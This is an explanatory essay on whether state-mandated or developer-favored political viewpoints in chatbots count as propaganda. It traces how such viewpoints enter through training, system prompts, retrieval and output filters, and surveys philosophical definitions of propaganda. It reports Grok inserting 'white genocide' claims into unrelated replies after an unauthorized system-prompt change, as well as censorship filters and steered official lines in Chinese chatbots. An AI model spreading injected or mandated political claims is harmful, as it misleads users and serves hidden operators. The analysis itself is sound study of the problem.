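# Are state-mandated or developer-favored viewpoints in chatbots propaganda?

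## How does a chatbot come to favor a political viewpoint?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek answer questions in ordinary language using large language models, which are programs trained on enormous amounts of text to generate writing. People ask chatbots political questions, and the answers vary by product. Some governments regulate what chatbots may tell users, and the companies that build them also make political choices. Critics call some of the resulting answers propaganda, while others call the same answers censorship, editorial policy or bias.

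In *Chinese tech startup DeepSeek's chatbot sparks discussion about AI competition* (Associated Press, January 28, 2025), Leung compared two chatbots' answers to the question "Is Taiwan part of China?" The chatbot from the Chinese company DeepSeek replied that Taiwan had been an integral part of China since ancient times, and added that "compatriots on both sides of the Taiwan Strait are connected by blood". Leung found a very similar statement in a 2022 Chinese government document. ChatGPT, from the American company OpenAI, replied that the answer depends on one's perspective. It laid out the positions of China, Taiwan and other countries, and described the island as operating as a "de facto independent country". Both companies have since replaced the models that gave these answers, but people still disagree about what to call the answers.

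Calling DeepSeek's answer "propaganda" may describe it or merely insult it. Reporters Without Borders, a press-freedom organization, applies the word to Chinese chatbots in the subtitle of *Controlling information in the age of AI*. In the United States, the usual accusation is bias, and both parties make it. Donald Trump and other conservatives say that chatbots lean against them, while Democrats fear that Trump's executive order demanding "neutral, nonpartisan tools" will push chatbots to the right, as Schaul reported in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (2026). A supporter of Beijing's position could also object to ChatGPT's phrase "de facto independent country". If "propaganda" means only "political speech that I dislike", all of these people can use the word and nobody learns anything from it. To be informative, it has to identify a feature that some answers have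 and others lack.

Definitions of propaganda differ, but several depend on who chose the message and for what purpose. Readers can't tell this from the wording of an answer alone. Two chatbots can print the same sentence about Taiwan, one because an official demanded it and the other because the sentence was common in its training text. Knowing how a viewpoint got into a chatbot therefore helps in judging whether it is propaganda.

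### Five places where a viewpoint can enter

A language model begins as a large set of numbers, called weights, that hold no knowledge. In pretraining, the first stage, the developer runs text from web pages, books and other sources through the model. The model predicts the next word, and the training software compares the prediction with the actual word and adjusts the weights slightly to make a better prediction more likely. After a vast number of repetitions, the model can plausibly continue almost any passage. It also reproduces patterns in its sources. If most documents in a language call Taiwan a province of China, the model becomes most likely to describe Taiwan that way in that language, whether or not the developer intended it.

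State-controlled media enter the training data along with everything else on the web. Nicolas Suzor, an Australian law professor who sits on the independent board that oversees Meta's content decisions, called the consequences an unexpected side effect of training, according to 聯合新聞網's *中國式審查正滲入美國AI模型 相關公司改善意願低* (2026), a Taiwanese summary of a Wall Street Journal report. Missing text also affects what a model learns. Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), point out that decades of online censorship have left little Chinese-language material about protests to train on. A model can therefore lack information about an event even if no one instructed it to hide that event.

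The developer chooses which collections of text to train the model on and what to filter out of them, but it did not write the text. A government can influence this text indirectly, by shaping what people publish, or directly, by regulating the data, as China does. Few developers release their training text, so users see almost none of it. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) could examine such text only for open-source models with accessible datasets, and needed software to sort the documents by political leaning.

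A pretrained model continues text, so given the question about Taiwan, it might produce four more questions instead of an answer, as if completing an exam paper. Post-training turns it into an assistant. People write sample answers for the model to imitate. Then, in a common method, the model produces two answers to the same question and a human rater marks the better one. A second model learns from many such choices to predict which answers raters prefer, and the developer adjusts the chatbot's weights until its answers score well by that prediction. Raters push the chatbot toward surveying both positions on Taiwan if they reward such answers, or toward the official Chinese formula if their instructions list it as the correct answer.

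Written rules guide this work, and a developer can also have another model grade answers against them. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents the Model Spec, a long public document, as the company's formal framework for how its models behave. TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook so ChatGPT can engage with more controversial topics* noted that one section of the Model Spec is titled "Assume an objective point of view". Such a document shows users what the company intended, but not how far training achieved it. Companies usually keep the instructions to individual raters, and the ratings themselves, private.

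The developer, or anyone else with a copy of the weights, controls post-training. Some companies let anyone download their models' weights, so another developer can continue the training. Nous Research, a laboratory in Texas, retrained Qwen3.8-27B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, "to reinforce Western values" and renamed it, according to Cybernews' *Americans re-educated Alibaba's AI to say things China usually censors* (2026).

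Researchers have not settled whether pretraining or post-training contributes more to political leanings. *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) puts the same multiple-choice questions to the pretrained and finished versions of models whose developers released both. A lean that appears only in the finished version must have arisen after pretraining. *What Is The Political Content* instead compares the stances in the training documents with those in the models' answers. The two methods have so far led to different conclusions.

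The system prompt can make a chatbot favor a viewpoint without any change to the model's weights. It contains instructions that the chatbot processes before the user's first message, and it can set a tone, forbid a subject or prescribe a position. Because it is ordinary text, an operator can rewrite it in minutes and change the answers every user gets. The operator may not be the developer. A bank or a school that builds a service on someone else's model writes its own instructions. Even a statement of fact in the system prompt can have political effects. In *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (2026), an analysis for the evaluation company Vals AI, Ozerov told models in the system prompt that a company in a particular country was using them. Some gave answers more favorable to China when the country was China than when it was the United States.

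Users can read parts of some system prompts. Anthropic, the American developer of Claude, publishes the core prompt of Claude Opus 5 on its website. In September 2026, Willison, a programmer who blogs about language models, asked Claude about rules that he could not find there. According to Claude's reply, the rules came from additional blocks of text, for features such as memory and web search, that the published page omits. A chatbot's account of its own instructions is imperfect evidence, but Willison accepted this one and concluded that crucial parts of the prompt remained unpublished.

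Many chatbots also search the web before they answer, a step called retrieval. The service sends a query to a search system and adds passages from the results to the model's input, and the model composes its answer from them. A model with no leaning on a subject can then reproduce the leaning of the pages that came up. Control over the answer is divided, since the developer chooses the search system and any preferred sources, the search system ranks the pages, and publishers, including state broadcasters, write them.

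Before the 2026 American midterm elections, OpenAI built one such preferred source, the voting-information service Democracy Works, into ChatGPT. Many of ChatGPT's answers about how to vote cited it. The citations were gone when Princeton University researchers repeated the questions about a week after the election, according to CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have voted for* (2026). A reader could notice that change because ChatGPT displays its links, which makes retrieval the easiest of the five places to inspect. However, the links don't show which pages the search passed over.

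The output filter comes last. It is separate software that checks an answer after the model has written some or all of it. DeepSeek's app appeared to use one in January 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that when users asked about the significance of Tiananmen Square, where Chinese troops killed pro-democracy protesters in 1989, the app began to type an account of the massacre, then replaced it with an apology. Gazzetta's *A Chinese AI censors by coordinates, not keywords* infers from this behavior that one system drafts the reply and another releases or blocks it, but acknowledges that nobody outside the company can verify this.

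Whoever runs the service controls the filter, sometimes under government orders. If the filter acts after text has appeared on the screen, users see the text disappear. If it acts earlier, they get a short refusal, which can look exactly like one the model learned in post-training.

A chatbot's answer can depend on which company operates the model. In Axios' *How DeepSeek and ChatGPT differed in our hands-on test* (2025), a reporter asked what happened in China on June 4, 1989. DeepSeek's own app declined to answer, while ChatGPT and a version of DeepSeek offered by the American search company Perplexity described the crackdown factually. DeepSeek's model is therefore unlikely to have simply lacked the information, but the comparison doesn't show why the app refused. Perplexity might have changed the weights, written different instructions, supplied search results or left out a filter.

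A chatbot's answer can also depend on the user. The consumer version of ChatGPT can draw on earlier conversations, so two people who type the same words may get different replies. CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) notes that audits of political answers typically leave this out. The language of the question can matter too. Ozerov hypothesizes that a model treats a question in Chinese as a sign that the user expects a mainland Chinese perspective.

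### Mandated, favored and absorbed viewpoints

Political viewpoints in chatbots also differ in why they are there. A *mandated viewpoint* is a political position that a chatbot expresses or protects because a state requires it. A chatbot can protect a position from criticism by refusing to discuss it. A *favored viewpoint* is one that a chatbot expresses because its developer or owner chose it. An *absorbed viewpoint* is one that a chatbot picked up from training data or search results without anyone at the developer choosing it.

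Each of these reasons can apply at more than one of the five places. A company that must satisfy a regulator can screen the pretraining text, instruct its raters, write a system prompt and install a filter, and may well do all four. An owner with strong opinions can do the same. An absorbed viewpoint, however, can enter only through the text that the model learned from or the pages that it retrieved.

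Pan and Xu similarly reserve "censorship" for restrictions that a government compels companies to carry out, and distinguish these from biases that a model inherits from the society around it. They also warn that comparing answers cannot by itself prove that regulation caused a difference. For example, DeepSeek's developer may have trained the model to give the official formula about Taiwan, the formula may have been so common in the pretraining text that no further training was necessary, or both may be true.

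Some cases don't fit neatly into one category. A developer might avoid a subject because it expects trouble from officials, even though they have not yet asked for anything. Another might discover that its chatbot has already absorbed a viewpoint and choose to keep it because it suits the company.

*Slant* is a measurable tendency of a chatbot's answers to favor one side, whatever its cause. Researchers find it by asking many questions and counting how often the answers favor each side. *Steering* is a deliberate change to a chatbot's training, instructions or filters that moves its answers toward a position. Identifying steering takes different evidence: a published rule, a leaked instruction, an admission, or a change in the answers that follows a known change to the product.

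Slant and steering can occur separately. A model that absorbed a lean from its training text has a slant that nobody steered. A developer that retrains a model to cancel an inherited lean has steered it, even if the model ends up with less slant than before. Nous Research announced its purpose, so it clearly steered Qwen. Whether the retrained model has a slant depends on where the person measuring it places the middle. A researcher in Beijing might well place it differently from Ozerov, who counts an answer as leaning toward China if it agrees with official positions, sides with government authority, or describes the Chinese government favorably from what he calls a Western liberal-democratic perspective.

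### Five stock cases

The following cases are simplified, and each states the cause of the chatbot's answer in advance to keep the focus on what to call it.

- A chatbot states its government's official line because the law requires it to.
- A chatbot refuses a question, or leaves out the relevant facts, because the law requires it to.
- A chatbot repeats claims from state media that were in its training data, although no official or developer asked it to.
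- A chatbot takes a political position because its owner ordered that position.
- A chatbot leans to one side although nobody decided that it should.

A chatbot can repeat state media, or merely lean toward a political viewpoint, without its developer having decided that it should. But somebody wrote the state media reports to serve a government's purposes, while the lean may come from thousands of writers who had no common purpose.

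The cause is rarely so certain with actual chatbots. Qwen has dismissed reports of concentration camps for Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in western China, as "baseless speculation", according to *Controlling information in the age of AI*. That resembles an official line stated under legal compulsion, but the same words could have come from state media in the training text. Qwen also fails to acknowledge the violent suppression of the 2019 Hong Kong protests, according to CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* (2026). This omission could reflect either an instruction or missing data. Elon Musk, whose company develops Grok, has said he wants the model to be more in line with his own views, according to Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026). His statement is evidence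 of motive, but proof of an order would have to come from the model's instructions or training.

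## What is propaganda?

Scholars have proposed conflicting definitions of propaganda, so whether any of the five stock cases counts depends on the definition used. Some definitions are based on a fault in the message. Others are based on how the message affects its audience's reasoning, or on whether it changes what people do together. An accurate news report that leaves things out is propaganda under some of these definitions but not others.

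### How the word became an accusation

The word "propaganda" comes from the Catholic Church. In 1622, Pope Gregory XV established the Congregatio de Propaganda Fide, an office for propagating the faith, to combat the rise of Protestantism (Hyzen, 2021, *Revisiting the Theoretical Foundations of Propaganda*). For centuries afterwards, propagating ideas simply meant spreading them. Spanish speakers still sometimes call ordinary election advertising *propaganda electoral*.

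Some American writers of the 1920s used the word neutrally too. In 1927 the political scientist Harold Lasswell described propaganda as the "manipulation of significant symbols", which could cover a recruiting poster or a church banner. Edward Bernays, a founder of the public relations industry, titled his 1928 book *Propaganda*. In a passage that Quaranto and Stanley quote in their survey, also titled *Propaganda*, he wrote that propaganda is good or bad depending on "the merit of the cause urged" and on whether the information is correct.

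The negative sense of "propaganda" became dominant largely after the Second World War. The philosopher Randal Marlin thinks the Allies contributed by applying the word only to their enemies' communications during the war. In *The Defectiveness of Propaganda*, the philosophers Bonard, Contesi and Marques give some evidence that English speakers now hear it as a criticism. They used software to find words that appear in similar contexts to "propaganda" in a large body of general reading, and the list of closest matches began with "nazi", "nazis" and "hitler". But the list also included "alliance" and "proclaimed", so it is better evidence of the topics people are reading about when they meet the word than of disapproval. In *Of Martyrs and Robots*, the philosopher Hyska noted that center-left American news coverage since 2016 had used "propaganda" to accuse both Russia and domestic outlets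 such as Fox of illegitimately influencing voters.

Some people still use the word "propaganda" approvingly. Martin Luther King said in a 1954 sermon that propaganda "does not have to be evil". Bonard and colleagues reply that King was speaking as a minister and using the word in its older religious sense of spreading the gospel. But Hyska (2022) points out in *Against Irrationalism in the Theory of Propaganda* that leftists in the United States and elsewhere have long called their own leaflets propaganda without meaning to criticize them. She concludes that different communities have related but different concepts, and that it would be arbitrary to declare one of them correct. She therefore thinks a definition should be a proposal chosen for a purpose, which in her case is political theory. Bonard and colleagues think that the pejorative sense is predominant, and that anyone who applies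 the word to honest and well-founded communication should give a reason.

This disagreement affects how much a counterexample proves. A definition meant to describe how people use the word fails if it excludes something that nearly everyone calls propaganda, but one meant as a proposal can exclude the occasional such case if the resulting concept is still useful.

### Early definitions

The most obvious definitions of propaganda are too wide or too narrow. In 1938 the Institute for Propaganda Analysis, an American organization that taught the public to recognize propaganda, defined it as any deliberate effort to influence other people's opinions or actions toward a predetermined end. This definition is too wide because it also covers a scientist who wins over her colleagues with good evidence.

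Propaganda does not seem to have to be false. The British stories in the First World War that German soldiers ate babies were false, but in an example from the philosopher Douglas Walton, the national news service of a country at war accurately reports a battle where its army lost few soldiers and leaves out another where it lost many.

Propaganda does not always depend on arousing emotion either. Tobacco companies used arguments that looked factual and scientific to try to undermine the evidence that smoking causes cancer. The psychologist Frederic Bartlett suggested in 1940 that propaganda gets people to adopt opinions without looking for reasons, but the philosopher Sheryl Tuttle Ross answered that a computer manual does this too.

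A textbook by Garth Jowett and Victoria O'Donnell gives a more careful definition, which is among the most widely cited. According to eCampusOntario's open teaching resource *What is Propaganda?*, the textbook describes propaganda as "the deliberate, systematic attempt to shape perceptions, manipulate cognitions, and direct behavior" to get a response that furthers the propagandist's aims. This excludes offhand remarks and accidental influence. The tobacco companies' campaigns of the 1950s and 1960s fit the whole definition, because the companies worked for years to influence the public, researchers and officials, and they profited from the result while smokers did not.

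eCampusOntario suggests replacing the word "propagandist" with "teacher". Most of the definition still fits, since teachers deliberately and systematically try to change how their pupils see things and how they behave. The proposed answer is that good teachers leave room for other conclusions. Jowett and O'Donnell themselves distinguish propaganda from persuasion, which they say tries to satisfy the needs of both sides. This helps, but it makes the verdict depend on what is really in the audience's interest. A health ministry that puts frightening pictures on cigarette packets pursues its own goal and probably benefits smokers as well. On this view the pictures are persuasion, although a propagandist might use exactly the same technique.

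### Faulty reasoning and faulty messages

Marlin defines propaganda as an organized attempt to influence a large audience through communication, in ways that "circumvent or suppress an individual's adequately informed, rational, reflective judgment" (quoted by Wimberly in *Propaganda*). Wartime atrocity stories are a good example, because they move people to hate an enemy before checking whether the stories are true. A calm argument can also qualify because, as Marlin explains, it may contain a hidden presupposition that affects people's reasoning without their noticing.

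The definition also covers some things that most people approve of, such as teaching small children that cruelty is wrong long before they can weigh the reasons. Marlin accepts this and concludes that some propaganda is desirable, including some religious teaching. Anyone who considers the word an accusation will instead take the example as a sign that the definition is too broad.

Ross, in a 2002 paper, looked for the fault in the message instead. She called her account the epistemic merit model, "epistemic" meaning "to do with knowledge". Something is propaganda if it meets four conditions:

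- The message has an epistemic defect, which is a fault in it as a guide to truth.
- Someone uses the message with the intention to persuade.
- The audience is a socially significant group of people.
- The persuasion is on behalf of a political institution, organization or cause.

Falsehood is one such defect, but Ross also includes messages that are inappropriate, or "connected to other beliefs in ways that are inapt, misleading, or unwarranted". Her approach differs from one that looks for bad reasoning. Someone who believes a lie in a newspaper that is nearly always right may have reasoned well, but the lie is still a defective message.

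Bonard and colleagues think that Ross's model is still one of the best available, and they refine it in four ways. First, they argue that the "message" must include what the words imply, because a true statement such as Walton's bulletin can still be defective. They draw on the philosopher Paul Grice's principle that listeners normally assume a speaker has told them everything relevant. People who hear about the battle with light losses will therefore conclude that it gives a fair picture of the war, a false conclusion that the broadcaster has invited.

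They apply the same idea to commands. About a year before the Rwandan genocide, the politician Léon Mugesera repeatedly told a Hutu audience, "Do not let yourselves be invaded". A command can't be true or false, but this one presupposed that the country's Tutsis were foreign invaders, which was false. If that had been true, it would have seemed to justify violence against them.

Bonard and colleagues also require propaganda to have "direct political ends". Without this requirement, Ross's conditions would cover school lessons in Newton's physics when a government puts them on the curriculum, because a political institution is then teaching a large group something that Einstein showed to be inaccurate. It would be odd to call those lessons propaganda. Lessons in "intelligent design", the claim that living things show the work of a designer, can meet the requirement. Their purpose is to keep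 pupils from believing in a theory of evolution that conflicts with certain religious views, which is political in a broad sense.

Bonard and colleagues also require that the people behind the message knew about the defect, or should have known. They imagine a politician who, in 2022, studies a report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, checks the research behind it, consults specialists, and then tells voters what it predicts about warming. In 2087 scientists discover that the prediction was wrong. The politician made a false statement to persuade people, but it would be unfair to call him a propagandist. The second option is needed because a Nazi who sincerely believed his own antisemitic posters was certainly producing propaganda. The words "should have known" leave plenty of room for dispute, because they depend on how much checking one can reasonably expect of somebody.

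Ross herself later doubted that propaganda needs an epistemic defect. In 2011 protesters outside the Wisconsin State Capitol sang new words to old tunes, mocking Governor Scott Walker and his budget bill. She thought the songs had "propaganda power" but also epistemic merit, because listeners could tell the exaggeration from the facts. Bonard and colleagues reply that readers of *Der Stürmer*, a Nazi newspaper, could equally have said that its caricatures were obvious exaggerations. Ross also conceded that one lyric, which called Walker a puppet, was unfair to a man who saw himself as a principled conservative. Bonard and colleagues conclude that the songs were propaganda if they were epistemically defective, and otherwise simply a protest. This keeps the definition consistent, but it can't persuade someone who already calls protest songs without such a defect propaganda.

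Jason Stanley's 2015 book *How Propaganda Works* distinguishes two kinds of propaganda. Both are contributions to public debate presented as embodying a political ideal, such as liberty, equality or objectivity. *Supporting* propaganda serves that ideal, but by stirring emotion or by other nonrational means. *Undermining* propaganda erodes the ideal it claims to embody. People fail to notice the contradiction because they hold a flawed ideology, a set of beliefs that resists evidence.

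Quaranto and Stanley illustrate undermining propaganda with Frederick Hoffman's 1896 book *Race Traits of the American Negro*. Hoffman used masses of statistics to argue that Black Americans were by nature sicklier and more criminal than white Americans, and he dismissed environmental explanations. Yet when European immigrants in northern cities had similar problems, he blamed their surroundings and recommended improving them. He invoked the ideal of objective science but let a racial stereotype determine which explanations he considered. In this later essay, Quaranto and Stanley assume that propaganda bypasses reason and try to explain how it does so while looking like reasoning. For example, a politician who announces "There are Muslims among us" says something true and relies on listeners to find it frightening.

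Stanley also applies the word to speech he admires. In 1965 King led civil rights marchers at Selma, Alabama, knowing they would meet extreme violence and that the press would show it to the country. Stanley considers this a paradigm of democratically acceptable propaganda. Bonard and colleagues object that the march doesn't fit his definitions. They argue that King neither undermined the ideal of nonviolence nor supported it by nonrational means, because sympathy for people beaten by police is a rational response.

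Other critics find the account too broad. Maitra (2016), in *Propaganda, Non-Rational Means, and Civic Rhetoric*, argues that it counts incompetent argument as propaganda, so that someone who defends liberty sincerely but badly becomes a propagandist. She would avoid this by giving emotion a larger role. *Propaganda about Propaganda* (2017), a critical article on Stanley's book, describes his definitions as contradictory, and as too broad in some respects and too narrow in others.

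### Propaganda without bad reasoning

Hyska calls Ross, Marlin and Stanley "irrationalists" because they all connect propaganda with some failure of reason in its audience. She thinks they are wrong and gives three kinds of counterexample.

The simplest case is the anti-union pamphlets in *Propaganda, Irrationality, and Group Agency* (Hyska, 2021). Employees are trying to form a union, and the managers hand out pamphlets about similar workplaces where the company responded to a union drive by outsourcing the work and the organizers lost their jobs. Hyska stipulates that the stories are all true and that the employees would be right to infer from them that forming a union will be difficult and risky. Someone who reads the pamphlet and decides not to join has responded sensibly to relevant evidence, but Hyska still considers the pamphlet propaganda.

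A defender of Ross might suspect that the managers left out successful union drives, which would make the pamphlet misleading in the same way as the bulletin. But Hyska can add those drives to the pamphlet, as long as the overall picture remains discouraging. Bonard and colleagues would then have to call it a warning or a threat rather than propaganda. Readers who agree with them have little reason to give up the epistemic condition, but readers who thought the pamphlet was propaganda all along do have a reason to.

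Hyska's second kind of case comes from authoritarian states. Under President Hafiz al-Asad, Syrian official discourse described him as the country's "premier pharmacist" and credited him with 99.2 percent of the vote. According to the political scientist Lisa Wedeen, nobody believed any of it. Haifeng Huang, who studies China, calls such material "hard propaganda" and argues that it is too crude to persuade anyone of its claims but shows that the state can dominate the media and make people listen to absurdities. Huang found that Chinese college students who were more familiar with government propaganda were more likely to think the government capable of maintaining order and less willing to express dissent, but no more satisfied with the government. This correlation is what Huang's explanation predicts, though it doesn't prove that the propaganda discouraged dissent.

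People who see such a display and conclude that the state is powerful are reasoning well. They also know what they are watching, whereas Marlin holds that propaganda succeeds only if its audience fails to recognize it. The Syrian case poses a different problem for Ross's model. The claim about the vote was false, so the message had a defect. But the belief the regime wanted to instill was that resistance was hopeless, which may well have been true.

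The third kind is "propaganda by the deed", an idea of nineteenth-century anarchists. In 1877 the police in Berne, Switzerland, attacked demonstrators for displaying a red flag. The anarchist Paul Brousse thought this taught Swiss workers, as no pamphlet could, that they were less free than they believed. In Hyska's terms, such events show people something instead of telling them, and it is rational to change one's mind because of evidence. Hyzen doesn't accept that a violent act is itself propaganda, because he considers the act and the communication about it separate events, even if the same people plan both. If he is right, the only counterexamples left in this group are the speeches and newspaper articles that explain the deed, and some of those may well mislead.

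Hyska argues that a message is propaganda only if it creates or destroys *group agency*, people's capacity to act together. A union has group agency, for example, because its members can strike. Hyska takes the idea from Hannah Arendt, who wrote that the true goal of totalitarian propaganda was "organization of the polity", not persuasion. The pamphlets prevent a union from forming, the television broadcasts discourage protest, and Brousse wanted the demonstration to encourage more of it. On her account, propaganda still changes what individuals believe, but these beliefs may be true or false, and people may hold them for good or bad reasons.

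This is only a necessary condition, so it can rule cases out but can't establish that something is propaganda. A poster that invites neighbors to start a choir also creates group agency, and Hyska doesn't say what else would distinguish it from propaganda. The condition may also exclude too much. Suppose false stories about a candidate change the votes of thousands of people, each of whom decides alone at home. Most people would call the stories propaganda even if nobody joined or left a group because of them.

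Hyska also has an argument that doesn't depend on examples. She says that propaganda matters to political theory, but one person can be irrational in a way that has no connection to politics, so a definition based on irrationality turns propaganda into a topic for the theory of knowledge. This objection is stronger against Marlin than against Ross, who makes a political cause one of her conditions. Against Ross, Hyska would have to argue that politics should be central to the definition rather than one condition among several.

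Hyska also denies that anyone has to intend a message as propaganda. Edward Herman and Noam Chomsky found that the American press, from roughly the mid-1960s to the 1980s, gave atrocities by America's adversaries more coverage, and more sympathetic coverage, than atrocities by the United States or its client states. They attributed this to the combined effect of newsrooms' need to attract advertisers and stay on good terms with official sources, not to a propaganda minister. Hyska wants to count such coverage as propaganda. To exclude flukes, she requires that the message was disposed to have the effect it had.

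### Propaganda that shapes how people live

Wimberly also thinks that philosophers have paid too much attention to beliefs. His evidence comes from the archives of propagandists, especially Bernays. Smoking in public was taboo for most American women in 1928, when the American Tobacco Company hired Bernays to get more women to smoke. A psychoanalyst advised him that women unconsciously associated cigarettes with male power. Bernays then arranged for society debutantes to smoke in the 1929 Easter parade in New York, where they told reporters that smoking was a matter of liberation. He called the campaign "Torches of Freedom".

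Wimberly grants that the campaign probably spread some unreasonable beliefs, but he thinks Bernays was mainly trying to create a new public of women for whom smoking in the street was part of who they were. A propagandist who has created such a public doesn't need to keep deceiving it, because its members do what the client wants out of custom. Wimberly concludes that propaganda governs people's conduct by creating and reshaping publics. He counts messages as only one means of doing this, along with office holiday parties, interior lighting and changes to traffic flow.

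Wimberly gives some reason to trust what Bernays wrote about his own methods. He says that he compared the published theories with client files and training documents and found that they matched. He admits that Bernays exaggerated his success, and he makes no claim about how well the methods worked.

One objection is that almost any marketing would then count as propaganda. Bonard and colleagues distinguish advertising from propaganda because a product is typically not a political cause. They count the tobacco companies' later campaigns as propaganda only because the companies were also trying to influence public policy. Wimberly answers that changing how a community lives is political even if nobody mentions voting. He adds that propaganda is an apparatus of institutions and relationships rather than a type of message, and that historians and economists must help to define its limits. This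 may be right about the public relations industry, but it gives little help to someone judging a single text.

The French sociologist Jacques Ellul argued in 1962 that modern propaganda aims to provoke action rather than change ideas. Quaranto and Stanley describe his two forms of propaganda. *Agitation* propaganda stirs people up against an existing order, in short bursts. *Integration* propaganda works slowly and continuously, and gets people to conform and accept their institutions as legitimate. For instance, when economic elites attribute their wealth to talent and hard work, the explanation pacifies people who have less and relieves the elites of guilt. Schools and the mass media spread such ideas to nearly everyone.

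Ellul describes propaganda as a two-stage process. Propagandists first build up "myths", which are powerful shared images of things like the nation, work or the hero. Later they connect a particular situation to a myth, so that people feel they must act and know what to do. Once people have acted, they need to justify what they did, and this commits them to the propaganda more firmly than any argument could.

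Such propaganda may consist entirely of facts. Ellul thought that people who read a mass of accurate statistics usually can't evaluate them and soon forget them, but keep the general impression they made, so honest content can still have an irrational effect. Both sides can therefore claim his support. Hyska and Wimberly cite him for the idea that propaganda targets action, while Quaranto and Stanley point out that, for Ellul, it does so by short-circuiting thought. Both readings are right, since he doesn't require the message to be defective but does require that propaganda bypass the audience's reason.

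Ellul's account makes it hard to say what isn't propaganda. Schools that teach children to work hard and love their country would count, however good the lessons, because they integrate children into a society. Ellul accepted something close to this conclusion. He thought that even an honest democratic government had to use propaganda, because public opinion was too changeable to follow and the government couldn't ignore it. Someone who agrees with him can't assume that calling something propaganda is enough to show misconduct.

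Hyzen also doesn't require propaganda to be false. He defines it as a sustained campaign of communication to enforce ideological goals, manage opinion and secure loyalty. Accurate information spread with good intentions can qualify if it serves those goals. A public health campaign could therefore be propaganda if it promoted an ideology along with the medical advice.

### One wartime bulletin

Suppose the news service in Walton's example belongs to a ministry. Every night it reports victories accurately but omits a defeat that its editors know involved heavy losses, because they want to keep up support for the war.

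Ross would call this propaganda, as would Bonard and colleagues, because the broadcasts mislead a large audience for a political purpose and the editors know it. Marlin would agree, since the audience's judgment is not adequately informed. So would Jowett and O'Donnell, because the omissions are deliberate, recur every night, and serve the ministry. Under Stanley's definitions, propaganda must involve an ideal. If the service claims to keep free citizens informed, it undermines that ideal, but if it only reads out the war news, it is less clear which ideal is involved. Hyska's condition is met if the broadcasts unite people behind the war effort or keep its opponents from organizing, but not if they only cheer up listeners at home.

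The verdicts change if nobody decided to hide the defeat. Perhaps the reporters depend on the army for transport, the army takes them only to places where it is winning, and the editors broadcast whatever comes in. The audience gets the same false picture, but nobody is deliberately giving it to them. Jowett and O'Donnell's definition no longer applies. For Ross, and for Bonard and colleagues, the broadcasts would be propaganda only if somebody, perhaps in the army, intended to persuade the public. Hyska doesn't require such a person, and Quaranto and Stanley also count as propaganda the kind of one-sided reporting that Herman and Chomsky describe. This difference is especially important for chatbots, because it is unclear whether a machine can intend anything.

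Alternatively, the editors may have done everything they could to learn about other battles but had no way of finding out about the defeat. Ross's original wording leaves it unclear whether they are propagandists in this case. Bonard and colleagues would say they are not, because they neither knew nor should have known that their report was misleading.

The sharpest disagreement is over messages that are true and complete. The enemy drops leaflets that describe both battles, give the correct losses, and argue soundly that the defending army can't win. Soldiers read them, think clearly about their situation, and surrender. Because nothing in the leaflets is false or misleading, and the soldiers reasoned well, Ross, Marlin and Bonard and colleagues have to deny that the leaflets are propaganda. Hyska can call them propaganda because they break up an army's ability to act together, and Jowett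 and O'Donnell's definition plausibly covers them too. Someone who wants the word to warn others about misleading messages has good reason to exclude the leaflets, while someone who wants to understand how governments influence large numbers of people has equally good reason to include them.

In the table below, "no" means that something can be propaganda without the feature, even if propaganda often has it. Hyska offers only a necessary condition, and Stanley doesn't claim that his definitions cover every case.

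| Account | Intent | Political cause | Mass audience | Epistemic defect | Bypassing of reason | Effect on group action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jowett and O'Donnell | Yes | No | Not stated | No | Unclear: "manipulate" suggests it | No |
| Marlin | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Ross (2002) | Yes, to persuade | Yes | A socially significant group | Yes | No | No |
| Bonard and colleagues | Yes, to persuade | Yes, with direct political ends | A socially significant group | Yes, and the sender knew or should have known | No | No |
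| Stanley (2015) | A political purpose | Yes | Not stated | No | Yes | No |
| Quaranto and Stanley | Not always | Usually | Usually | No | Yes | No |
| Ellul | An aim of producing action or conformity | Political or social | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, though not always joint action |
| Hyska | No | Yes, through the effect on groups | Not stated | No | No | Yes |
| Wimberly | Yes | No separate cause: shaping how people live is political | Yes | No | No | Yes, on the conduct of publics |
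| Hyzen | Yes | An ideological cause | No | No | No | No |

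## Who is speaking, and does it matter what they intend or believe?

Most definitions of propaganda require a propagandist, someone who uses a message to influence other people. With a chatbot, it can be hard to say who that is. In May 2025, Grok began inserting comments about an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa into its replies to unrelated questions, including some about cats and cartoons. In an abstract for the Czech Academy of Sciences' workshop *AI & Propaganda* (2025), the philosopher Nick Young attributes this to tampering with the system prompt. The model generated the comments, but somebody had altered its instructions, and Grok's developer, xAI, which delivered the comments to users, called the change an "unauthorized modification".

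### The model, the developer, the operator and the state

The case for blaming the model is that it chooses the words and can fit its arguments to the person asking, and nobody at the company reads an answer before the user does. Young replies that language models are unlikely to be intentional agents "in any interesting way", so calling them propagandists is implausible. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), by contrast, attributes to a model an "effective intent", the outcomes it prioritizes, and an "effective belief", its internal representation of reality. But even on this view, prioritizing the user's pleasure doesn't by itself give a model a political purpose, which several definitions of propaganda require.

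The developer is a more natural candidate, since it can have political purposes and decides how to train the model. But it can't foresee most of the model's answers, and it may be obeying an order. An operator, such as a school that builds a homework helper on someone else's model, is responsible for what it writes in the system prompt. The school is harder to blame for the model's existing position on Taiwan, unless it knew about that position and kept the model because of it.

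A state that requires a political answer has a purpose in doing so and the power to enforce it. It usually doesn't write the sentence the user reads, but this is a weak defense, since a ministry that hands a newsreader a bulletin is still a propagandist. Ross's conditions allow for this, because they concern whether someone uses the message to persuade on behalf of a political institution, whoever wrote it. Quaranto and Stanley also point out that propaganda rarely has a single individual author.

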